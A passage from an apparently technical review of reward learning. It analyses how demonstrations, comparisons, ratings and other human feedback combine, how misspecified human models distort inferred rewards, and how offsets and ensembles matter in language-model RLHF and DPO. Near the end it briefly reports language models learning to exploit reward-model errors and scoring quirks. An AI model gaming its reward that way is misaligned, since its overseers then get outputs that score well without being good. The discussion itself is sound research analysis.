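| Stops | 84.1 / 16.9 | 90.0 / 15.0 | 46.1 / 41.7 |
| Demonstrations and ratings | 99.7 / 99.1 | 94.1 / 88.2 | 82.0 / 55.5 |
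| All four | 100.0 / 61.9 | 100.0 / 52.9 | 95.3 / 46.3 |

In the main test, the full mixture beat each feedback type used alone in all three grids. When the total amount of feedback was equal, the mixture matched the best single type on the cliff grid and did much worse than comparisons alone on the other two. Most of its advantage therefore came from the extra feedback.

Demonstrations with ratings are the exception. This pair kept a large lead on the cliff grid and a smaller one on the sparse grid, though it lost to comparisons on the grid with traps. These results are decent evidence that some pairs are worth mixing even when the total amount of feedback stays the same. The test somewhat favors mixtures, because Baur and colleagues searched for the best split between types, over at least 125 trials per mixture, and scored each trial by the true return. Someone still learning the reward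 can't score trials that way.

The scores are also noisy. Ratings alone, with 64 items in both tests, scored 41.1 on the cliff grid in one and 61.6 in the other.

Baur and colleagues write that, in their three control tasks, mixtures with the same total amount of feedback consistently match or beat the best single type. Two of these tasks are weak evidence for this, because almost every kind of feedback scored close to 100. In the third, a lunar lander task with 256 feedback items, the best mixture scored 112.4, lower than the 115.7 for demonstrations alone.

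### Splitting a fixed budget

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, used fixed totals of feedback in their main experiments. They first looked for an amount of comparisons and an amount of demonstrations that would each, alone, let their method do moderately well. They then gave learners that use both types half of each amount.

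The method, LEOPARD, turns all feedback into rankings of trajectories. It ranks good demonstrations above whatever the learning agent currently does, and deliberately bad ones below it. A Boltzmann model then gives the probability that a trajectory i beats everything ranked below it:

exp(βG(i)) / [exp(βG(i)) + Σₖ exp(βG(k))],

where k runs over the lower-ranked trajectories. Training minimizes the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, plus a penalty on abrupt changes in reward. A pair in the wrong order adds at least log 2 to that sum, so a total below log 2 guarantees that the learned reward agrees with every ranking. The guarantee covers only the feedback received. Many other rewards may agree with it too.

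Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks with simulated feedback and 16 runs each. The table shows the final true reward and its standard error.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
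| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

Combining comparisons with good demonstrations scored higher than using either alone on Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking, but on both tasks the lead over demonstrations alone is smaller than its standard error. On the other two tasks, good demonstrations alone did better than the combination. Replacing half of the good demonstrations with bad ones helped on Cliff Walking but sharply lowered scores on Half Cheetah and Ant. The paper describes the full mixture as the best on Cliff Walking, but in its own figures the full mixture scored 514, while good and bad demonstrations scored 883. Those figures also exclude a few runs with extreme losses, including three of the 16 that used good demonstrations alone.

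LEOPARD did much better than two existing ways of combining comparisons with demonstrations. On Half Cheetah it scored 5,650, and the better of the other two scored 1,540. All three methods learned from the same mix of feedback, so this shows that LEOPARD uses feedback well, not that mixing feedback types helps. On Cliff Walking, LEOPARD scored 670 with comparisons and good demonstrations, while an older method scored 849 with demonstrations alone.

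### Averaging separately learned rewards

Metz and colleagues simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, mostly robot locomotion and driving. The types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. A description gives a score to a cluster of similar states and actions. Each type had 10,000 items. They trained a separate reward model on each type and then averaged the six models' predictions. One version of the average gave less weight to uncertain models.

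The average matched the best single type on Half Cheetah. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, it did no better than a typical single type, even though it used six datasets instead of one. In preliminary runs on Half Cheetah that combined two types at a time, every pair without corrections did better than either of its types alone. Corrections, the weakest type there, lowered the performance of the mixtures that included them.

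Averaging rewards learned from different feedback types is a poor way to combine them because the average need not fit all the feedback. Suppose that in the gamble example one learner uses noiseless comparisons and learns g = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.6, while another uses an optimal demonstration and learns g = 0.1, b = 0 and c = 0. Each reward fits its own data. Their average values the gamble at 0.275 and the safe option at 0.3, so it favors the safe option, although the demonstration showed that the gamble is better. The second reward multiplied by 10 would fit the demonstration just as well, but the average would then favor the gamble. A learner that keeps only rewards consistent with both sources always gambles.

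Averaging separately trained rewards is harmless if they all have the right optimal actions, because the average then has the same optimal actions. Any damage comes from rewards that are wrong about some decision, and its size depends on their scale, which the feedback may not determine. Baur and colleagues found that averaging scored 54.9 on the cliff grid and 47.3 on the grid with traps, compared with 100 and 95.3 for fitting one reward to all the feedback.

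### Better rewards and better policies

Baur and colleagues also used the EPIC distance to measure how close the learned rewards were to the true one. This distance is zero for rewards that differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and an added constant. In the main test, the full mixture had the smallest distance and the highest return on both the cliff grid and the grid with traps.

When totals were equal, the two measures gave different rankings. On the grid with traps, the full mixture again had the smallest distance, 0.478, but a return of only 46.3. Comparisons had a distance of 0.633 and a return of 74.5. This can happen when a reward is accurate for most of the grid but wrong about the few cells that determine the best route.

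Metz and colleagues found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward was only weakly related to the return of the resulting policy. In Humanoid, agents came close to expert performance with poorly correlated rewards, while in Ant, well-correlated rewards led to poor policies. The Humanoid result doesn't necessarily mean that the learned rewards were wrong, because correlation is sensitive to shaping. In the corridor example, one of the two equivalent rewards is high exactly where the other is low. Brown and colleagues report only returns, so we can't tell whether LEOPARD's mixtures recovered the reward any better.

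### Tests in changed environments

To test transfer, Baur and colleagues kept each learned reward fixed, changed the environment and trained a new policy. They made actions in the grids fail at random, altered the proportions of a two-part pendulum, and added gravity and wind to the lunar lander. In the grids and the pendulum task, rewards from the full mixture generally transferred better than rewards from single types. In the lunar lander, rewards from demonstrations alone also transferred well.

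It is unclear how much of this came from mixing. According to an appendix, the tests used the reward models trained on equal total amounts of feedback, but the appendix has the same statement about another experiment, whose baseline scores match those of the models trained on unequal totals. If the mixture had more feedback here too, the extra feedback may again explain its advantage.

In a transfer test by Bıyık and colleagues, 15 participants taught a robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The robot then did the task in a different layout. Participants judged that it performed better after the mixed feedback than after the demonstrations alone.

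When the robot learned from demonstrations alone, it often did not try to reach the goal. In several cases the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which stood closer to the robot in one of the new layouts. Demonstrations from a single layout can allow this kind of error, because a robot can copy them well without learning how to trade off reaching the goal against avoiding the obstacle. But many participants struggled to steer the arm, so poor demonstrations could also explain the result, and the experiment did not test whether more demonstrations would have fixed the problem.

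### Would a single type have caught up?

In the grids of Baur and colleagues, actions have deterministic outcomes during training, the reward depends only on the cell, and the simulated people make mistakes that depend on the reward. Theory suggests that under these conditions, unlimited feedback of any one of the four types would determine the reward up to changes that the EPIC distance ignores. The distances for single types in the main test, from 0.41 to 0.72, must therefore come from limited data or imperfect training, not from ambiguity that the mixture could remove.

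The scores for stops partly support this. When the number of stops increased from 64 to 256, the learner's score rose from 16.9 to 84.1 on the cliff grid and from 15.0 to 90.0 on the sparse grid, so it was still improving quickly. On the grid with traps, the score rose only from 41.7 to 46.1, which could be a plateau, but two measurements are too few to tell.

The simulated comparisons for LEOPARD also contain Boltzmann errors. They cover segments of equal length, so they can't determine a constant added to the reward at each step. That constant can't affect the choice of policy, because Brown and colleagues gave every episode a fixed length. With enough varied comparisons, the learner should need no demonstrations. The paper's learning curves can't confirm this, because the agent gains practice as well as feedback over the rounds of training they track.

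Metz and colleagues come closer to a setting where mixing could lower ambiguity, because the simulated person in their main experiments never makes a mistake when comparing segments. Another feedback type could then reveal more than the order of the segments. But they average separate rewards instead of looking for one that fits all the feedback, so their experiment can't show whether the feedback types would have resolved each other's ambiguity.

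A direct test would use noiseless comparisons and random outcomes, as in the gamble example. One learner would receive more and more comparisons, and another would receive the same comparisons plus a few demonstrations. The theory predicts that only the second would learn whether to gamble at p = 0.5.

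## What if the model of the human is wrong?

The results on ambiguity assume that the learner knows how people turn a reward into feedback, but real learners usually guess. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note that earlier work mostly left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every feedback type. A wrong β is a fairly mild error. A learner can also be wrong about how people plan, and then a second feedback type may expose the mistake or make the learner more confident in it.

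### When β is unknown

As with comparisons, a learner that doesn't know β can't find the scale of the reward from any Boltzmann source, and a second feedback type with its own unknown coefficient doesn't help. Suppose that in the gamble example the demonstrator has a coefficient β₁ = 2 and the people making comparisons have β₂ = 1. The learner knows neither number, but it can observe three log-odds:

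β₁[(g + b)/2 − c] = 0.2

β₂(g − c) = 0.6

β₂(c − b) = 0.4.

Subtracting half the third equation from half the second gives β₂[(g + b)/2 − c] = 0.1, and dividing the first equation by this gives β₁/β₂ = 2. The learner can therefore infer that the demonstrator is twice as reliable as the people making comparisons. But doubling every reward and halving both coefficients leaves all three equations true, so the learner still can't infer more about the reward than it could from the comparisons alone.

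*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a learner with the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator still ranks all policies correctly. The error changes only the scale of the reward, which matters when the learner has to weigh that reward against something else, such as the resources in the earlier example or a second person's reward. Suppose a robot acts for both Carla and Dev. Carla has β = 1 and prefers the gamble by 0.1, while Dev has β = 2 and prefers the safe option by 0.08. If the robot assumes β = 1 for both, it overestimates Dev's preference as 0.16 because he makes fewer mistakes, and it chooses the safe option even though the gamble is better in total by 0.02.

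A wrong β can also make the learner choose the wrong policy when two sources measure different parts of the reward. For example, the learner might infer the gamble's advantage at p = 0.5 from demonstrations, and g − b from comparisons of the good outcome with the bad one. The gamble's advantage at p = 0.3 is the first quantity minus 0.2 times the second. If the true values are 0.1 and 1, that advantage is −0.1, so the learner should not gamble. But if the demonstrator's β is 3 and the learner assumes 1, it estimates the first quantity as 0.3, calculates an advantage of 0.1, and wrongly gambles. Comparing the safe outcome with the other two would prevent this mistake, because the learner could then work out the ratio of the two sources' β values.

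### Estimating β from a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β separately for each feedback type. They first tell people which reward to pursue and collect feedback about it. Because this reward is known, they can find the β that best fits the feedback, and then use that β to learn an unknown reward.

With little data, assuming a β that is too high does more harm than assuming one that is too low. Suppose the gamble's true advantage is 0.1, the learner is deciding between 0.1 and −0.1, and the demonstrator mistakenly plays safe once. That choice favours −0.1 by a factor of e^(0.1β), which is 1.1 if the learner assumes β = 1 but about 22,000 if it assumes β = 100. At β = 100, one mistake is enough to make the learner nearly certain of the wrong answer. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among those that fit best, whatever β the learner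 assumes.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about ranking policies. The theorem assumes unlimited data and allows rewards of any size, but Ghosal and colleagues gave their learner five pieces of feedback and a fixed list of 1,000 possible rewards.

In another test of the method, seven people gave feedback in a grid world, with deliberately slippery controls for demonstrations. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request, because it also uses β to predict which type will be more informative. Seven people is a small sample, and the method needs people who can adopt someone else's goal on request.

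### When the planning process is unknown

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the noise model is known. It describes a person by a reward and a planner, which is any function that turns rewards into policies. The learner knows the policy perfectly and has to work out which planner and reward produced it. The table gives four explanations for why someone always gambles at p = 0.5.

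| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action | g = 1, b = 0, c = 0.4 |
| Gambles whatever the reward is | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for gambling, 0 for playing safe |
| Takes the worst action | g = −1, b = 0, c = −0.4 |

Every reward fits every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy. Observing the person at other values of p doesn't help, since a planner can ignore the reward there too. The learner then can't guarantee a regret below half the worst possible regret. For example, if rewards can be anything from −1 to 1, either option could have a regret of 2, and tossing a coin between them could still have a regret of 1.

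We can't distinguish what people want from the exact opposite by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any such program can be extended to output the policy by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines turn the policy into an explanation like the second or third in the table. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than these two. The fourth explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only adds a minus sign to the planner and another to the reward.

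The argument assumes a programming language in which these extra steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is considerably more complex than the explanations that ignore what the person wants. For instance, it would have to specify why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They give informal reasons for the conjecture but don't prove it.

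They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or what counts as reasonable planning that the learner cannot deduce from their behaviour.

### Does a second feedback type help?

Answering a comparison is also behaviour, and the process that produces the answers is also unknown. For any reward, some process that ignores the reward produces the observed answers, just as some planner produces the observed actions. Combining the two sources therefore rules out no reward. For example, the negated reward fits both if the person acts against their own wishes and answers every question backwards.

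Comparisons do help if the learner can assume something about how people answer them. If the answers are honest, even noiseless comparisons rule out the last three explanations in the table, because they show that g > c > b. If the learner also trusts the Boltzmann model of the comparisons, it can infer that x, the position of the safe outcome on the scale from bad to good, is 0.4. Demonstrations then provide evidence about how the person plans, since the learner already knows what the person wants.

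Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand, Bob is playing confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. One could ask her whether she would rather win, but someone trying to flatter Bob might lie. Asking her as a second source of feedback is useful only if people's answers are easier to interpret than their actions.

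People's behaviour can also change during the experiment. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes assume a fixed policy. Someone still learning that p = 0.5 may play safe at first and gamble later, even though their reward stays the same.

### Which errors can a learner tolerate?

Most reward learners use one model of the human even though it is partly wrong. Skalse argues in his thesis that some error is unavoidable, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. He adds that learning the model from data can make it more accurate but not perfect.

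The table shows which errors in the model of the human still allow a guarantee that the result is correct, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The results assume unlimited demonstrations in one environment.

| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that preserve the best policy | Errors that preserve the ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | Only a wrong β |
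| Maximum-causal-entropy | A wrong weight on entropy, and others that are hard to describe | Only a wrong weight on entropy |
| Optimal, showing every optimal action | None | None, and even a correct model doesn't guarantee the ranking |

The Boltzmann model is the most robust to errors about how the human behaves. For example, a demonstrator who gambles 90% of the time for every reward that favours the gamble isn't Boltzmann-rational. A learner that assumes β = 1 overestimates the gamble's advantage as 2.2, but it still gambles. The optimality model isn't robust to any such errors, because the learner treats the demonstrated actions as exactly the optimal ones.

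None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the resulting errors with a distance between rewards, which is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. They prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a distance of about 0.5. In the gamble example, a learner that uses p = 0.51 could fit the demonstrations with a reward for which g − b = 20. At the true p of 0.5, the safe option is better by 0.1 under that reward.

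Skalse and Abate also prove that if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour, as in both noisy models, then nearly opposite rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. For example, a demonstrator with β = 1 gambles 50.025% of the time if the gamble is better by 0.001 and 49.975% of the time if it is worse by 0.001. A learner could easily confuse these two cases, but it would lose only 0.001. The distance treats this as the largest possible error because it ignores scale. The theorem about tiny errors in p also relies on extreme rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these results, provided the true reward is still allowed.

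Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they give conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate object that these conditions require a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have.

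Simulations suggest that ordinary biases can matter too. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know how a simulated person is irrational with learners that assume Boltzmann noise. The wrong assumption harms reward inference far more than the irrationality itself does. In one grid, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they don't see a distant one. A learner that assumes the person saw both concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

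Estimating β can't fix every bias. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, it reduced regret for short-sighted people but not for optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes.

### A cautious demonstrator

Skalse and Abate suggest combining demonstrations with other data to deal with wrong models. Whether this works depends on the other data.

Suppose the demonstrator in the gamble example is risk-averse and values a reward of r at √r. At p = 0.5, the gamble is worth 0.5 to them and the safe option is worth √0.4, or about 0.63, so they always choose the safe option. The learner should gamble, because it will face the same choice thousands of times and only the total reward matters.

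A learner that assumes an optimal demonstrator concludes that the safe outcome is better than the average of the other two. Noiseless comparisons show that g > c > b. Together, these imply that x is between 0.5 and 1. This range excludes the true value of 0.4, but it is consistent with all the data.

The learner now has less ambiguity than with the comparisons alone, but it makes worse choices. Suppose it must choose at p = 0.7, knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and picks the option with the smaller worst-case regret. With only the comparisons, it gambles, with a worst-case regret of 0.3 and an actual regret of zero. Adding the demonstration makes it play safe, with a calculated worst-case regret of 0.2 but an actual regret of 0.3.

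More demonstrations make the learner more confident in its mistake. The cautious demonstrator gambles only when p exceeds 0.63, so after observing them at many values of p, the learner wrongly concludes that x is 0.63. At that point, it has removed all the ambiguity that could affect its choice.

It is also debatable whether 0.63 is a mistake. It is the right value for a single gamble if caution is part of what the person wants, but the right value is 0.4 if caution is a flaw in their planning. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the person's behaviour alone cannot show which is true.

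### Using one source to check another

Boltzmann comparisons would expose the conflict, because they show that x is 0.4, whatever β is, while the demonstrations require x to be above 0.5. No reward satisfies both, so at least one of the models must be wrong.

Demonstrations in one environment cannot provide this warning if the learner assumes Boltzmann noise. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that any policy that takes every action with positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. The learner can therefore always find a reward that fits, and it can detect an error only if a second source measures something the demonstrations also measure. In this example, noiseless comparisons overlap too little with the demonstration to reveal an error, because they allow x to be on either side of 0.5.

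An empty intersection doesn't show which model is wrong. One way to investigate is to test whether the comparisons' log-odds add along a chain, as the Boltzmann model predicts. If they do, the model of the demonstrator is more likely to be wrong.

With noisy data, the learner may have to look for the conflict. Suppose the cautious demonstrator also makes Boltzmann mistakes with β = 1, and 1,600 choices give an estimated advantage of −0.13 for the gamble. About 1,700 comparisons give 0.10, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. A learner that fits one reward to all the data gets roughly the average, −0.016, with a smaller standard error of 0.035. It then avoids the gamble, although the two estimates are more than three standard errors apart. Baur and colleagues combine feedback this way, by multiplying probabilities. Their noise models give conflicting feedback a small but positive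 probability, so the result is a compromise instead of an empty set. Fitting each source separately before combining them would reveal the disagreement.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes methods in which a robot checks how well its possible rewards explain a person's feedback and flags any feedback they can't explain. The paper's own method identifies what the demonstrations left unclear and uses this to choose which comparisons to ask for next.

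Agreement between sources is weaker evidence if both could have the same flaw. If the people comparing outcomes also value them at √r, Boltzmann comparisons give gaps of 0.37 and 0.63, so the learner again estimates x as 0.63. Because the comparisons agree with the cautious demonstrator, the learner has no warning that x should be 0.4.

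## Do demonstrations and comparisons complement each other in language model training?

Language model developers routinely use both demonstrations and comparisons. People first write good responses to a set of prompts, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate those responses. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores responses. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses that score higher.

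This is a one-step decision problem in which the prompt x is the start state, the response y is the action, and the reward is r(x, y). Nothing random happens between a response and its reward, so S′-redistribution does not apply. Comparisons therefore do not have the main advantage they had in the gamble example.

### One offset for each prompt

Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann noise with β = 1. The log-odds of preferring response y₁ to y₂ for a prompt x are therefore r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

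In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out that two rewards predict the same choices if they differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x), because f(x) cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. If people make unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses, their choices determine every difference in reward between responses to the same prompt. This leaves only one unknown offset per prompt, just as corrections leave one per start state.

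Demonstrations leave the same offset if people write according to a softmax policy. Rafailov and colleagues do not state this result, but we can derive it from a formula they use for trained models. Suppose a person writes response y with probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(βr(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here π₀ describes the writer's habits, meaning how often they would write each response if they had no preference. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses. Taking logarithms, as for the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, gives

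r(x, y) = (1/β) log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + (1/β) log Z(x).

If the learner knows β and π₀, unlimited demonstrations determine the first term. They can't determine the second term, which depends only on the prompt, because adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor and leaves the writer's behaviour unchanged.

With unlimited data on every response, demonstrations and comparisons are redundant because the same rewards fit both. Combining them still leaves every offset undetermined. Demonstrations provide less information about rewards than comparisons if the learner doesn't know the writer's habits, since a response may be common only because it is easy to write. If β is also unknown, demonstrations leave the scale of the rewards undetermined too.

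For example, suppose an easy question has two possible responses, worth 2 and 1, and a hard question has two, worth −1 and −2. Responses worth less than 0 are unacceptable. With β = 1, people prefer the better response 73.1% of the time for both questions, and writers without particular habits produce it equally often. Neither the comparisons nor the demonstrations show that both responses to the hard question are unacceptable.

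### When the offset matters

The offset doesn't affect which response to a given prompt is best. It also doesn't affect the ideal result of the reinforcement learning stage. That stage maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The penalty is α times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Adding f(x) to the reward changes this objective by the same amount for every model, so the best model stays the same.

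Rafailov and colleagues note that training can still become unstable if nothing corrects for the offset. Some algorithms remove it automatically. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes each response's score and subtracts the average score of other responses to the same prompt.

The offset does matter for quality thresholds. Best-of-N sampling, a common technique, generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score. For the hard question above, it would return the response worth −1 with no sign that anything was wrong. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) reports that the number of unacceptable responses accepted more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. A larger N gives the reward model more chances to overrate a poor response.

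Comparing scores across prompts is unreliable for the same reason. A developer might use average scores to find the questions a model handles worst, but a reward model could score the responses to both questions at 0.5 and −0.5 and still fit all the feedback.

When several reward models are added together, their offsets don't affect which response scores highest, because they sum to a single offset shared by every response. The offsets can change the choice if developers transform the scores before adding them. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) discusses a log-sigmoid transformation, log[1/(1 + e^(−r))], which makes further improvements count for less once a response is good. Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while B scores 0 and 1. After the transformation, A totals −0.82 and B totals −1.01, so A wins. Adding 3 to both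 helpfulness scores would fit the same comparisons, but the totals would become −0.70 and −0.36, and B would win.

That paper measures rewards relative to a reference response. This makes the scores well defined, but a score of zero means that a response is as good as the reference, which may be poor.

### How to remove the offset

The table shows what remains unknown after adding other feedback to unlimited same-prompt comparisons with a known β.

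| Added feedback | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | One offset per prompt |
| One absolute rating per prompt, on a known scale | Nothing |
| Cross-prompt comparisons that link all the prompts | One offset shared by all prompts |
| An option to reject every response | Each prompt's threshold for rejection |

One rating is enough for each prompt because the comparisons give the differences between its responses. If a rater gives the better response to the hard question a score of −1, and the comparisons put the other response one point lower, the other must be worth −2. But raters have to use the same standard for every prompt. If they grade hard questions more leniently, each prompt again has its own unknown zero point.

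In a cross-prompt comparison, people judge which of two responses to different prompts is better. If they prefer the worse response to the easy question over the better response to the hard one 88.1% of the time, the log-odds give a reward gap of 2 between those responses, which links the two prompts' reward offsets. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends such comparisons for a different reason: responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so people make fewer mistakes. People may find it hard, though, to compare responses as different as a good poem and a correct sum.

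Rho and Lee instead let people reject all the responses. They treat rejection as another option in the Boltzmann model and set its reward to zero, so a response's reward is the log-odds of choosing it over rejection. If the acceptability threshold is 0 for both questions above, people reject both responses to the easy question 9.0% of the time and both responses to the hard one 66.5% of the time. However, people may have different thresholds for different prompts, so this method shows whether a response is good enough for its prompt but doesn't put responses to different prompts on one scale.

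Rho and Lee's system generates responses in small batches and stops when one exceeds the threshold. In a film-review task, it reduced false acceptances by 70% compared with ordinary best-of-N sampling. The method needs data in which rejections appear at their true frequency. If someone balanced the dataset by discarding half the rejections, every learned reward would rise by log 2, or about 0.69, and a response worth −0.5 would appear acceptable. Rho and Lee point out that an existing dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for cases where neither response was valid, but its creators excluded those cases, even though this data could have determined the offset.

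### Responses that no feedback covers

A dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the possible responses to a prompt. If a response appears in no comparison, the data don't constrain its reward, and a neural network's score for it depends on how the network generalizes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward r(x, y) in the Bradley–Terry model with α log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], where π is the language model and π_ref is the reference model. Zeng and colleagues give an example from earlier work in which the reference model produces each of two responses half the time and never produces a third. The only feedback is that the first response is better than the second. The language model fits this comparison perfectly if it never produces the second response and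 sometimes produces the first, so it could produce the third 99% of the time.

Reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty avoids this result, because the penalty is infinite for any response the reference model never produces. But real language models give almost every response some probability, so the penalty is usually finite. Suppose the reference model produces a bad response 1% of the time, and the reward model scores it 1 point above all the others. With α = 0.1, the best model under the penalty multiplies that response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and produces it 99.6% of the time.

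The example doesn't show which method works better on new material. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, beat them 26% of the time. Zeng and colleagues cite a dialogue experiment in which PPO won 42% of the head-to-head comparisons and DPO won 30%.

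Demonstrations and comparisons can complement each other when data is limited, even though they would be redundant with unlimited data. Zeng and colleagues observe that a comparison concerns only two responses, while the softmax model treats a demonstration as a choice from all possible responses. If someone demonstrates the first response in the example, and training also maximizes its probability, the model can't give the third response a 99% probability.

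The extra information depends on the strong assumption that the writer considered every possible response, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If a writer gives a clumsy proof because they didn't think of an elegant one, the learner counts this as evidence against the elegant proof. A comparison of the two proofs would correct the mistake.

### Do reward models disagree where data are missing?

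One way to look for gaps is to train several reward models on the same feedback and see where they differ. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings. The models gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Constant offsets between the models could produce this spread even if they agreed on which response is better, but the differences between responses' scores also vary, according to an appendix.

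*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the standard deviation of several reward models' scores to detect responses unlike the training data. It makes sense to subtract each model's average score for the prompt first, so that offsets between models don't count as disagreement.

Optimization can find these disagreements. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trained pairs of language models to generate comparisons on which an ensemble disagrees. On new prompts, the average variance within the ensemble rose from 0.0051 to 0.0139. The share of comparisons above a high-variance threshold rose from 10% to 33.7%. This is good evidence that regions of high disagreement exist and that a model can learn to reach them. Ordinary training optimizes for high scores instead of disagreement, so it may reach them less often.

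The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a language model's outputs gradually move away from the reward model's training data during reinforcement learning, which can make the scores less accurate and easier to exploit. This can happen even when the reward model is highly accurate on a standard test. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best reward models match 94% of human preferences on one benchmark and 84% on its successor, but still give equally good responses different scores, which language models can learn to exploit.

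Banerjee and colleagues respond by penalizing departures from the reference model more heavily where the ensemble's scores vary more. In a simulation with three options, a learner that ignored variance did worse than random choice 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for one that used it. The simulation gave the learner the uncertainty of each estimate, whereas a real ensemble can miss an error that all its members share.

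### Training one reward on both types

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of combining demonstrations and comparisons. Its method alternates between improving the language model and updating a reward model. Each reward update raises the scores of demonstrations relative to the language model's own responses, and of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. If the language model drifts towards responses that the original data don't cover, those responses are added to the training data and treated as worse than the demonstrations.

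Li and colleagues show that, for a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, demonstrations alone or comparisons alone determine the rewards once the reward of one response is fixed. The policy learned from both is a weighted average of the policies learned from each, which reduces variance. In this simplified case, joint training only speeds up learning.

The standard method, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, instead adds the two estimated rewards. With unlimited data, this counts the true reward twice, though the order of the responses is still correct. If one of two responses is worth 1 more than the other, and α and β are both 1, writers produce the better response 73.1% of the time, but the final model produces it 88.1% of the time.

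Li and colleagues used about 61,000 comparisons and 208,000 demonstrations in the larger of their language model experiments. Zeng and colleagues report the resulting reward models' accuracy at choosing the preferred response on the RewardBench test. A reward model trained on comparisons alone scored 71.15%, and one trained on both types of feedback scored 72.63%. Accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 69.22% to 76.75%, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 56.58% to 55.37%.

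The offset cannot explain this gain, because RewardBench compares responses to the same prompt. The gain was concentrated in reasoning, which suggests that the demonstrations covered material missing from the comparisons, since a general reduction in noise should have helped more evenly. This evidence is weak because the combined model was trained on 208,000 items beyond the full set of comparisons, and no other model was given that many extra comparisons. The rejected responses paired with the demonstrations also came from a fixed starting model, so the test didn't use the method's ability to adapt as the language model produces new kinds of responses.

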